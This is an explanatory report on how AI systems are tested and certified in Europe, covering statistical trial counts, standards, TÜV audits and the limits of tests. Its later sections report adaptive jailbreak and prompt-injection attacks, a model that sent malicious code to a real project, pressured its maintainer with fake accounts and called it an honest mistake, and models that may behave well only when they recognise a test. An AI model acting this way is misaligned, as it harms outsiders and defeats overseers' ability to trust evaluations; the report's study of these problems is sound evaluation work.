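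Long tasks are the hardest to test because an assistant with 20 possible actions at each step can take ten steps in about ten trillion ways. ISO's draft covers reachability, which is whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a forbidden state, such as a robot arm inside the area where people walk. However, ISO advises using statistical methods for this only if the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester tries enough sequences. A robot arm with a few movements might qualify, but an office assistant that can write any email to anyone almost certainly doesn't, so the draft offers little help with the systems that many companies now most want to use.

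### How many trials a claim needs

If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, not zero. This is because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing every trial, and that chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails in less than 1 per cent of cases, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 per cent. A claim of less than one in a million would need three million trials without a failure.

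If the system fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 475 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of "less than 1 per cent". A provider who dismisses that failure as a fluke and leaves it out of the results can therefore make the same claim with about 175 fewer trials.

The rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Three hundred small variations on one CV are closer to one trial than to 300. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which is easy for a misread number plate but much harder for a subtly wrong summary of a contract.

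The calculation works for accidents caused by rain or dirty lenses, but attackers look for a system's weak points and can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Passing 3,000 trials doesn't rule this out, because a rate of 0.1 per cent also gives the attacker a 63 per cent chance over 1,000 attempts, which software can make in an afternoon. To support the claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 5,800 independent attempts without a success.

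The 63 per cent figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next message, which can push the chance well above 63 per cent. The 1 per cent may instead mean that one wording in a hundred works every time, in which case the first person to find it can post it online and everyone else can succeed at the first attempt. The chance can also be lower than 63 per cent, because 100 variations of an idea that never works achieve no more than one. The bound of 3/n further assumes that the tester's attacks resemble those of future attackers, which testers cannot ensure because they cannot randomly sample attacks that have not yet been invented.

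A useful security report describes the effort behind a result. "Two specialists with full access found no successful attack in 20 working days" is less impressive than "99.9 per cent secure", but it helps a buyer more, because the buyer can ask whether a likely attacker would have more time, more skill or better access than the specialists.

### What each level of access allows

A tester with access only to the interface can submit inputs and read the outputs, like any customer. This is enough to measure accuracy, stability under noise and the success rate of prompt injections. One advantage is that the tester examines the whole product, including any filters the provider has put around the model.

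The tester can also search for adversarial inputs this way, but slowly. ETSI sorts attack techniques by whether they need full knowledge of the model or none. Some of those that need none estimate the gradient from repeated queries. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a tester who tried each pixel slightly lighter and slightly darker would need about 100,000 queries for one step of the search. Other methods need far fewer, and some use only the system's final decision. Even so, a limit of 1,000 queries a day makes most of these searches impractical for the tester, though perhaps not for a criminal who spreads the queries across 500 accounts.

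Access to the provider's documents and training data helps the tester decide what to test. Someone who can see the training data can check whether it contains any of the test images, which is impossible from outside. If it contains only a dozen images from one type of machine, the tester knows to look for errors on images from that type. The records may also show which suppliers could have tampered with the data and which failures the developers have already seen. But the provider wrote the documents and may have left things out, which would make them less useful.

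With access to the weights, the tester can compute the gradient directly in a single calculation instead of asking those 100,000 questions. Layer-by-layer formal proofs are possible only with this access. The tester can also watch the network's internal values while it runs, or train a copy further to see which abilities lie behind its refusals. ETSI also describes coverage criteria, the simplest of which counts how many of the network's internal units the test inputs have activated. Software engineers have long used a similar measure to see which lines of code their tests have run. High coverage shows that the tester has tried varied inputs, but the outputs may still be wrong.

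Casper, Ezell and colleagues were right that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems, but auditors who have only the weights would miss some too. An auditor can't tell from the weights where the training data came from, or find a hidden trigger just by reading billions of numbers. Tests on the bare model also leave out the filters around it, so an auditor ideally has both the weights and the finished product.

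Many providers cannot hand over the weights because they have never had them. A small firm that sells a CV-ranking tool, for example, may have built it on a large language model that it rents from another company over the internet. The firm's tester then has to work with the interface and the firm's own documents, unless the model's developer agrees to help.

### What the standards prescribe

ISO's series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, has three parts. The first is a technical report on existing methods, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted without changes in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). The second, on formal methods, has been a full standard since August 2023. The third, on statistical methods, was still a draft when voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO.

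The draft of the third part requires an organisation to define the domain, name the disturbances that the system should withstand, choose suitable data and measures, justify these choices in writing, and set a threshold before the test. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from choosing one to fit the results. Once the system is in use, the organisation has to collect new data regularly and test against the same threshold, more often if the risk is high. ISO advises using a few less common measures, such as one based on the geometry of the network's outputs, only to compare networks, because the figures mean little by themselves.

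The draft contains no pass marks. The organisation sets the threshold according to the task, the context and good practice. One maker of X-ray software could allow a drop of two points on blurred images and another a drop of ten, and both could comply with the draft. A single threshold would be hard to set in a standard that applies to everything from lift sensors to translation programs. A buyer who reads "tested according to ISO/IEC 24029" therefore learns how the system was tested, but still has to ask for the threshold and the result.

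None of these three documents gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. To provide one, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

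The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along than the other relevant standard. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards institute DIN, lists 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the draft. Under the draft, a provider examines the system's circumstances, then its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then chooses protective measures. The chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, the exploitation of flaws in the model, and "red-team" tests, in which specialists combine several methods as a real attacker would. It also covers how much the tester should assume an attacker knows and when in a system's life to test again.

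The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a protective measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for each attack and type of system. The clause on threats to generative AI, including large language models, is about a page long, while data poisoning alone gets two. This seems a strange balance for a standard that will apply to many products built on language models. Providers may also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify it in their documentation. For most high-risk systems, the provider will also be the one judging that justification.

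CEN and CENELEC (2025) have introduced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and wait until the next version to address the comments. Using the shortcut for prEN 18282 would save time, but the first version would contain weaknesses that commenters had pointed out.

The robustness standard is much further behind. In May 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of prEN 18229, a series on trustworthy AI. By July 2026 the second part dealt with transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body that listed no part on robustness. Separate projects for robustness and accuracy began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee can presumably reuse its earlier work,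 but it has only 16 months from that date until 2 December 2027, when the rules for listed high-risk uses begin to apply.

If the committee is late and the Commission issues no common specifications, providers of biometric systems will probably need a notified body. That body would also have no European standard for robustness to test against, so it would have to agree on methods and thresholds with each provider or use its own.

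In the meantime, providers can turn to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), a European standard with basic security requirements, for guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also has a cybersecurity guideline that includes protection against adversarial attacks. The Commission did not request either document for the AI Act, so following them gives a provider no presumption that its system complies with the Act.

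## How TÜV organisations test and certify AI systems today

Until the European standards are ready, TÜV companies test AI systems mostly against criteria they wrote themselves. Providers pay for these tests voluntarily, except where an older law, such as the one on medical devices, already requires a notified body. Some services examine a single AI system and others examine the company behind it, so a buyer who sees only the TÜV mark may not know which was examined.

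TÜV AUSTRIA has published a detailed account of its method. It began developing an audit catalogue in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and presented the first version in 2021. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg joined the work a year later. Since 2023 the three have had a joint company, TRUSTIFAI, to sell the audits. In their 2025 white paper, Schweighofer and colleagues describe the current catalogue and the mistakes that auditors encountered when using it. They all work for these four organisations, so this is the sellers' own account, but it is specific enough for an outsider to criticise.

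### An audit from start to finish

The catalogue has three parts: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core, and their 13 sections cover each stage of a system from the first idea to daily operation.

One example in the white paper is a program that detects scratches in photographs of painted metal parts. The parts come from one type of machine, used at several sites in Austria. Suppose the program's maker wants it certified.

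The auditors first require the company to describe the business problem, the program's task and the people involved in developing it. This step is useful because in some audits they found that a simple rule from an expert could have done the job without machine learning.

Next, the company defines the domain, meaning the conditions for which it built the program. TÜV AUSTRIA wants a definition in three parts:

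- how the photographs come about and where customers will use the program;
- the technical conditions that a photograph must meet, such as its resolution and the sizes and colours of the parts;
- a procedure for drawing a random sample from everything that fits this description.

A factory owner can tell from the first two parts whether the program suits his machine, but he needs to know the sampling procedure to interpret the accuracy figure. Suppose 80 per cent of the factory's parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. A program that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores about 80 per cent on a random sample of the factory's output, but only 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. To score 80 per cent on the equal sample, it must judge at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly, even if it makes no mistakes on the blue ones. Both samples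 are legitimate. A random sample predicts the number of mistakes on an average day. An equal sample protects a customer who paints mostly in red, because mistakes on red parts lower the score more.

The company then sets minimum performance levels, ideally before it starts development. It derives them from the business case, the law and a risk analysis. A program that misses a scratch may lead to a complaint, but a similar program that misses a crack in a brake disc could kill someone, so it needs a much stricter threshold. Some qualities, such as how easily a user can intervene, have no natural numerical measure, and the auditors judge them case by case.

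Schweighofer and colleagues want stronger statistical proof for especially critical requirements, based on the risk the developers are willing to bear. This rule is questionable because a failure of the brake program would endanger the people in the car, who usually won't include its developers.

#### Drawing the sample and running the test

The test photographs must come from the defined domain and be independent of the training data, and the developers should not be able to see them. But people can read the written definition of the domain differently, for example by disagreeing about whether "normal factory lighting" includes a flickering tube. The white paper borrows an idea from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. It takes the domain to be whatever reasonably informed users would together understand the text to mean. This is a sensible way to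 settle a dispute, but an auditor will usually have to guess what such users would think.

The auditors begin the test by assuming that the program is not good enough, then look for evidence against that assumption. In the white paper's worked example, the minimum accuracy is 90 per cent and the program classifies 94 of 100 cases correctly. A program that only just reached 90 per cent would do at least this well about 12 per cent of the time. The usual limit for ruling out luck is 5 per cent, so the program does not pass. If it classifies 188 of 200 cases correctly, which is also 94 per cent, the probability drops to about 3 per cent and it passes.

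This rule protects the buyer more than the provider. A program with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would fail the 200-case test about four times in ten, so a provider that expects its program to score near the threshold has a good reason to pay for a larger sample.

Repeated testing weakens the protection. Suppose the company tries ten versions of its program, all slightly below the standard, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be about 40 per cent. It is lower if all ten are tested on the same photographs, but still well above 5 per cent. One remedy in the white paper is to divide the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests, so that each version would have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. This works only if the auditors know how many versions the company has tried.

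#### Unusual inputs, attacks and daily use

A program that performs well inside its domain must also handle inputs from outside it. The company must name the abnormal situations it expects, collect test data for each, and measure how reliably the program recognises them. For the scratch detector, abnormal situations might include a dirty lens and a green part. The program also needs a fallback, such as sending the part to a human inspector.

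TÜV AUSTRIA also wants companies to watch for gradual changes in the data. If the factory switches to a glossier paint, for example, reflections may start to look like scratches. Because some changes are harmless, TÜV AUSTRIA wants companies to check the program's performance at the same time. A month with more red parts than usual is not a problem if the program handles both colours well.

The company has to list the attacks someone might try, consider possible defences, and test the program with current attack methods. If it has built in a defence, it must also measure how much the defence helps.

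The catalogue nevertheless covers security less thoroughly than any other area. Its requirements for attacks on the model mainly concern altered inputs. In 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues still listed data poisoning, privacy attacks and the misuse of language models as future work. The catalogue sets only a baseline for conventional software security, and TÜV AUSTRIA refers systems with relevant risks to separate certification, for example under ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or IEC 62443 for industrial control systems. An audit under this version of the catalogue is decent evidence that a scratch detector finds scratches, but weak evidence that a chatbot will keep its users' data secret or ignore instructions hidden in a document.

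At the end, the auditors check how the company monitors the program in use, what happens when it fails, and whether the documentation is complete. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from TRUSTIFAI, a company can already buy the whole sequence, which includes a first review, a gap analysis, a technical inspection and a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, tells companies that they need not wait for finished standards. However, a later standard may contain requirements that the audit did not cover.

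### Mistakes that the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues publish a selection of typical mistakes from their audits, without counting how often each occurred. They write most about data leakage, for example when images of the same patient appear in both the training and test data.

In a well-known case from 2017, a research team working on pneumonia detection randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into a training set and a validation set, so many patients had images in both. When the team later kept each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. The TÜV auditors found a similar problem at a company that had put some frames of a video into the training data and other frames from the same video into the test data.

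Other leaks are harder to spot:

- A model for recognising birds by their calls may learn the wrong thing if the recordings of each species come from a different website. One site may compress its audio files and another may not, so the model can tell the species apart by the file quality.
- A company may adjust all its data to a common scale before it sets the test data aside. The averages used for the adjustment then carry information from the test data into the training.
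- A model that predicts share prices may train on prices from after the date it is supposed to predict, because someone split the data at random instead of by time.

One way to find a leak is to train a model on one input feature at a time. If a single feature, such as a column in a table, is almost enough to predict the answer, it may contain the answer in another form. Schweighofer and colleagues also recommend being suspicious of any result that looks too good.

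Many of the other mistakes involve tests that do not match the intended use. One system was meant for all of Europe, but its training and test data came only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Another company used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of collecting real images, so its system was never trained or tested on real examples of those conditions. Some developers used too few test cases or reported only accuracy. Others examined unusual cases and found a systematic weakness, but ignored it because the overall score looked good enough. Some companies had not considered malicious users, or had never checked how the AI Act classifies their system.

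The listed mistakes raise doubts about a law that leaves most providers to check themselves. These companies had volunteered for an audit, so they were probably not the most careless in the market. But without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors found such mistakes in a tenth of their audits or in nearly all of them.

### The joint certification programme

The German TÜV companies have so far sold AI certificates under separate schemes. On 26 November 2026 the heads of the TÜV organisations presented their first joint programme at a conference in Berlin. TÜV AI.Lab developed the procedures. The programme will start regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. In September TÜV-Verband had still expected to offer it from the end of 2026, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung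 für vertrauenswürdige KI*. Common criteria should make it harder for a provider to shop among the TÜV companies for the easiest test, although it can still go to one of their competitors.

Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three examinations, which customers can choose independently of one another:

- *AI Core Check* covers basic requirements for quality and safety, and is for systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category.
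- *AI Risk Coverage* deals with the risks of a particular use. The examiners read documents and visit the provider to check how it limits those risks.
- *AI Assurance* adds tests of selected properties of the system, for example how well it withstands unexpected inputs.

These differences matter to a buyer. If a chatbot advises families on nursing care, an examiner for AI Risk Coverage might read the company's plan for preventing wrong advice about medication and ask the staff how they handle complaints. For AI Assurance, someone would also have to test the chatbot with questions, including misspelled and contradictory ones, and count the bad answers. A company could truthfully advertise either certificate as a TÜV certificate for its AI. Even with AI Assurance, the buyer would want to know which properties the examiners selected, because a chatbot that copes well with spelling mistakes may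 still follow an attacker's instructions.

Three partners took part in the pilots: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name refers to nursing care. The TÜV-Verband describes the pilot phase as successfully completed, which could mean that the systems did well or only that the procedure was workable. Hesse's report does not include details of which systems the partners submitted, which examinations they went through, what faults the examiners found or whether any system failed at first. The final criteria are supposed to draw on the pilots, so the programme's launch date was set before its criteria were final.

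Without the thresholds and the pilot results, nobody outside the TÜV companies can judge how demanding the programme is. Publishing them need not embarrass the partners, since TÜV AUSTRIA described the mistakes from its audits without naming any customers.

The TÜV-Verband supports the launch with a survey of 1,009 people in Germany by the polling institute forsa. Of those surveyed, 73 per cent considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. For safety tests, 55 per cent would most trust independent testing organisations, and 6 per cent the manufacturers. These figures explain why a company might want the certificate, but they are not evidence that the tests are good. People who trust a seal may trust it for qualities the examiners never checked.

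### Marks for low-risk systems

Several other schemes cover systems that the AI Act hardly regulates. TÜV SÜD, for example, has a mark for what it calls low-risk AI. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, the first uses include software that saves energy by controlling automatic sliding doors, and driverless vehicles that move goods around a warehouse.

In the warehouse example, the result depends on which function the provider submits. A program that plans the shortest route to a shelf may well be low-risk, but one that stops the vehicle in front of a worker has a safety function, and its failure could injure someone. A mark that covers only the route planning is not evidence that the vehicle will stop.

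TÜV Saarland has published the requirements for its own seal online. *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) begins with checks on whether the product is an AI system and whether it involves a practice that the law prohibits. It also includes requirements on transparency. The requirements draw on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI.

MISSION KI, a German initiative, has taken a broader approach with a voluntary minimum quality standard for low-risk AI in all industries. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* names the partners in developing it: the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, VDE, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and CertifAI. Many of these organisations sell AI testing or advice, so they have practical experience but would also gain customers if the standard became popular. Fraunhofer IAIS describes the standard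 as compatible with the AI Act. Following it may therefore make it easier for a company to comply later if its product moves into a high-risk use, but the company would still have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

### Certificates for companies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, not a product. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the rules, responsibilities and routines an organisation follows when it develops or uses AI. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* presents the standard as helping organisations run AI in a structured, responsible and lawful way.

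An auditor might ask a recruitment company who approves a new version of its CV-screening tool, how it records complaints, and whether managers review the risks every year. All the answers could be satisfactory even if the tool ranks applicants badly. Good routines make the company more likely to notice and fix the fault, so the certificate has some value. But the auditor does not have to measure the tool's error rate, so a customer who wants to know it must ask for a separate test.

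Companies can already get accredited certification for management systems, but accredited schemes for the technical quality of AI have lagged behind. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to the speed of research, which makes it hard to agree on a fixed list of technical requirements. They expected the first accredited schemes with more technical content to appear before the AI Act's assessments become compulsory.

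The AI Act has its own requirements for quality management, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that a provider meets them.

### What a voluntary certificate is worth in law

Schweighofer and colleagues state that their scheme is neither accredited nor part of the assessment by notified bodies under the AI Act. They use "certification" to mean a statement that a system meets the requirements in TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue. Such a statement does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes.

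TÜV SÜD offers an "Attestation of Conformity" for AI products, which is easy to confuse with the EU declaration of conformity. As TÜV SÜD itself explains, the manufacturer issues that declaration. The maker of a CV-screening tool or an exam-grading program may assess its own high-risk system, so TÜV SÜD's statement to customers that AI in higher risk classes needs a check by a notified body is too broad.

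A market surveillance authority does not have to accept a voluntary certificate, but the test report behind it may be useful evidence. The report could also help the provider if the authority considers a fine, because the Act requires authorities to take into account whether a provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that paid for a serious outside test and fixed the faults is in a better position than one that never looked for faults. The report would count against a provider that received bad results and sold the system anyway.

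The AI Act gives direct legal effect to one type of voluntary certificate. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers, provided the Commission has published a reference to the scheme in the Official Journal. The TÜV companies' own AI marks are private and do not have this effect.

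Other laws limit how a provider may advertise a certificate. Under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, a product may carry private marks beside the CE mark only if they do not obscure the CE mark's meaning. EU consumer law forbids traders from displaying a quality mark without permission or claiming an approval they do not have. In a 2016 case about a test mark in an online shop, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that consumers have a considerable interest in learning which criteria the tester applied. A seller who advertises with such a mark must therefore give them a way to find out.

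For an AI system, that information should include the exact version, the domain, the thresholds and the date of the test. If TÜV AUSTRIA certified version 3 of the scratch detector for red and blue parts, the certificate would be no evidence about green parts. It would also be poor evidence about version 4, even if the company changed only the training data.

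## Whether a passed test predicts safe behaviour in use

A hospital that buys a certified diagnostic program wants to know how well the program will read next year's X-rays, but the tester only knows how well it read a sample of older ones. As Schweighofer and colleagues explain, results on fresh test data predict future performance if the test data and the future data come independently from the same unchanging process. After the sale, this assumption can fail because conditions change, attackers study the defences, or the provider updates the system. Another problem is that the most advanced models may behave better when they recognise a test.

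### New places and new patients

The best-known measurements of this problem are several years old. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested it on images from a third. The network rated a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it than a random patient without it 93% of the time on new images from the first two systems, and 82% of the time on images from the third. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

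The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. About 34 per cent of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the other, so recognising the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia at those two hospitals but not at the third.

The American software company Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the program on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and published a score of 0.63 in 2021. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays.

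Even a program with the same error rates everywhere can be less useful at a new site where fewer people are sick. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of sick patients and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy ones. Half of its alarms are correct in a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, but only about 8 per cent are correct in a screening programme where one person in a hundred is sick.

Approval documents often contain little that would help a buyer predict such a drop. In 2025 Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator had authorised. Only about 56 per cent had a reported clinical performance study at the time of approval, and about one in twelve of those studies was prospective, meaning that it followed patients from the start rather than relying on old records.

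A hospital can reduce this uncertainty cheaply by running the program on 400 of its own past images before using it. If the program reads 95 per cent correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The outside test is still useful for ruling out programs not worth trying locally.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers test their defences against a fixed list of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed.

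*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks tailored to each one. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful information, and others to stop hidden instructions from hijacking the model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

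With modest effort, attackers can succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared lightweight defences on two freely downloadable models, first with a fixed benchmark and then with an attacker who had ten attempts. The extra attempts raised the attacker's success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one model, the fixed benchmark also ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a buyer relying on it would have chosen the weaker one.

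The best defence in that comparison rewrote every request to make an attack harder, and checked every answer before the user saw it. A persistent attacker still defeated it on up to 45 per cent of the harmful behaviours tested, and the defence raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused by 10 to 18 percentage points. Bayoumi and colleagues have released 664 of the successful attacks. These will help later testers, but developers will also be able to train against this fixed list.

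Expensive commercial defences are also vulnerable. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated technique that produces general-purpose attacks against the best-defended systems.

Defences are still useful. The testers in *The Attacker Moves Second* used considerable resources, and few job applicants would do the same to deceive a CV-screening tool, but a criminal group hoping to empty bank accounts might. A provider should therefore expect that someone will eventually put in more effort than the testers did.

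EU lawmakers have accepted this reasoning in one area. In July 2026 they banned the sale of AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. In the preamble, they expect providers to plan for foreseeable attempts to get around these safeguards and to correct failures observed or reported later.

### Models that recognise a test

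In late July 2026 AISI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. In its exercises, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

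XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an honest mistake and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

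In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a freak event. They ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
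| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 after Mythos 5, so judging by these figures it had almost eliminated the problem. But the newer models also wrote much more often that someone might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set for them. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of the runs where researchers could read its full written reasoning.

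The improvement may therefore mean that the newer models respect limits more, or that they have become better at recognising tests and behave well in them. Suppose a model attacks in 30 per cent of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the tester will see attacks in 0.3 per cent of runs, while the rate in real use could be close to 30 per cent. Nobody has shown that any of these models behaves like this, but the results alone cannot rule it out.

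A model's suspicions can also make it look worse than it is, because a model that believes the whole environment is fake may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. It still broke the rules of the exercise. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in a separate report on the model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, that it often considered what the exercise permitted and attacked anyway.

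A model's belief that a situation is fake does little to excuse its behaviour, because the belief can be wrong. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who found talk of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal use.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about how to interpret the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence for its suggestion. In a September assessment of four other incidents, it reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It measured this reduction on a test that it had kept out of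 training.

According to the same assessment, when Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's exercises, the rate for those two newer models was 1 per cent or less. The scenarios and the definitions of harm differed, but certificates based on each test alone would have given very different impressions of the same models.

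Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. AISI's researchers replayed the July incident to Mythos 5 with up to 16 added clues that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough clues, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of clues. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

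Testers can try to make their tests look more like real use, but this is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures.

This problem mainly concerns general-purpose models and the agents built on them. A program that looks for scratches on painted metal cannot detect that it is being tested unless a dishonest provider builds in a way to do so, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

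### Updates after the test

AISI's table also shows that one version's result poorly predicts the next version's. A company that tested its agent with GPT-5.5 and then switched to GPT-6 Astra would have seen the rate of attempted attacks in these exercises rise from 0 to 32 per cent. The exercises are very different from ranking CVs, so these figures don't apply to a recruitment tool, but its provider still has no good reason to assume that an old result holds for a new model.

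Under the AI Act, an update requires a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The preamble to the original Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Who makes this judgement depends on how the system was assessed. If a notified body assessed it under Annex VII of the Act, the provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. A provider that assessed its own system decides alone, and it has an incentive to treat its changes as minor.

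Customers can also trigger the rule. If a hospital retrains a diagnostic program on its own patients' data and this amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment.

Changes planned in advance are exempt because the assessor can examine the plan. This examination is only useful if the plan is specific. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has a similar scheme for medical devices, expects a description of the planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. For example, a maker of X-ray software could plan to retrain the program every six months, test each new version on the same 2,000 images kept out of training, and release it only if it finds at least as many tumours as the certified version.

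A provider might instead write that it will "replace the underlying language model from time to time", and argue that the change was foreseen and so is not a substantial modification. An authority would have good grounds to reject that argument, because an assessor cannot assess a model that does not exist yet. If the provider rents the model over the internet, the model's developer can change it overnight, so the provider may not control the timing either.

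Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, each may seem too small to affect compliance, but the tenth version is five points less accurate than the certified version. Providers can detect this by comparing every new version with the certified one instead of the previous one.

### Why an imperfect test can still be worth having

Supporters of outside testing can accept most of this evidence and still argue that an imperfect test reduces the buyer's risk. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and the test detects 12 of them and fails none of the sound ones. The test misses eight faulty systems, but 88 systems pass, so the buyer's risk of getting a faulty one falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. The benefit would shrink if buyers took the certificate as proof of safety and stopped checking for themselves.

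The argument assumes that an outside tester finds faults that the provider would have missed, and there is some direct evidence for this. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and about half of their attempts to take over the computer the agent was using succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

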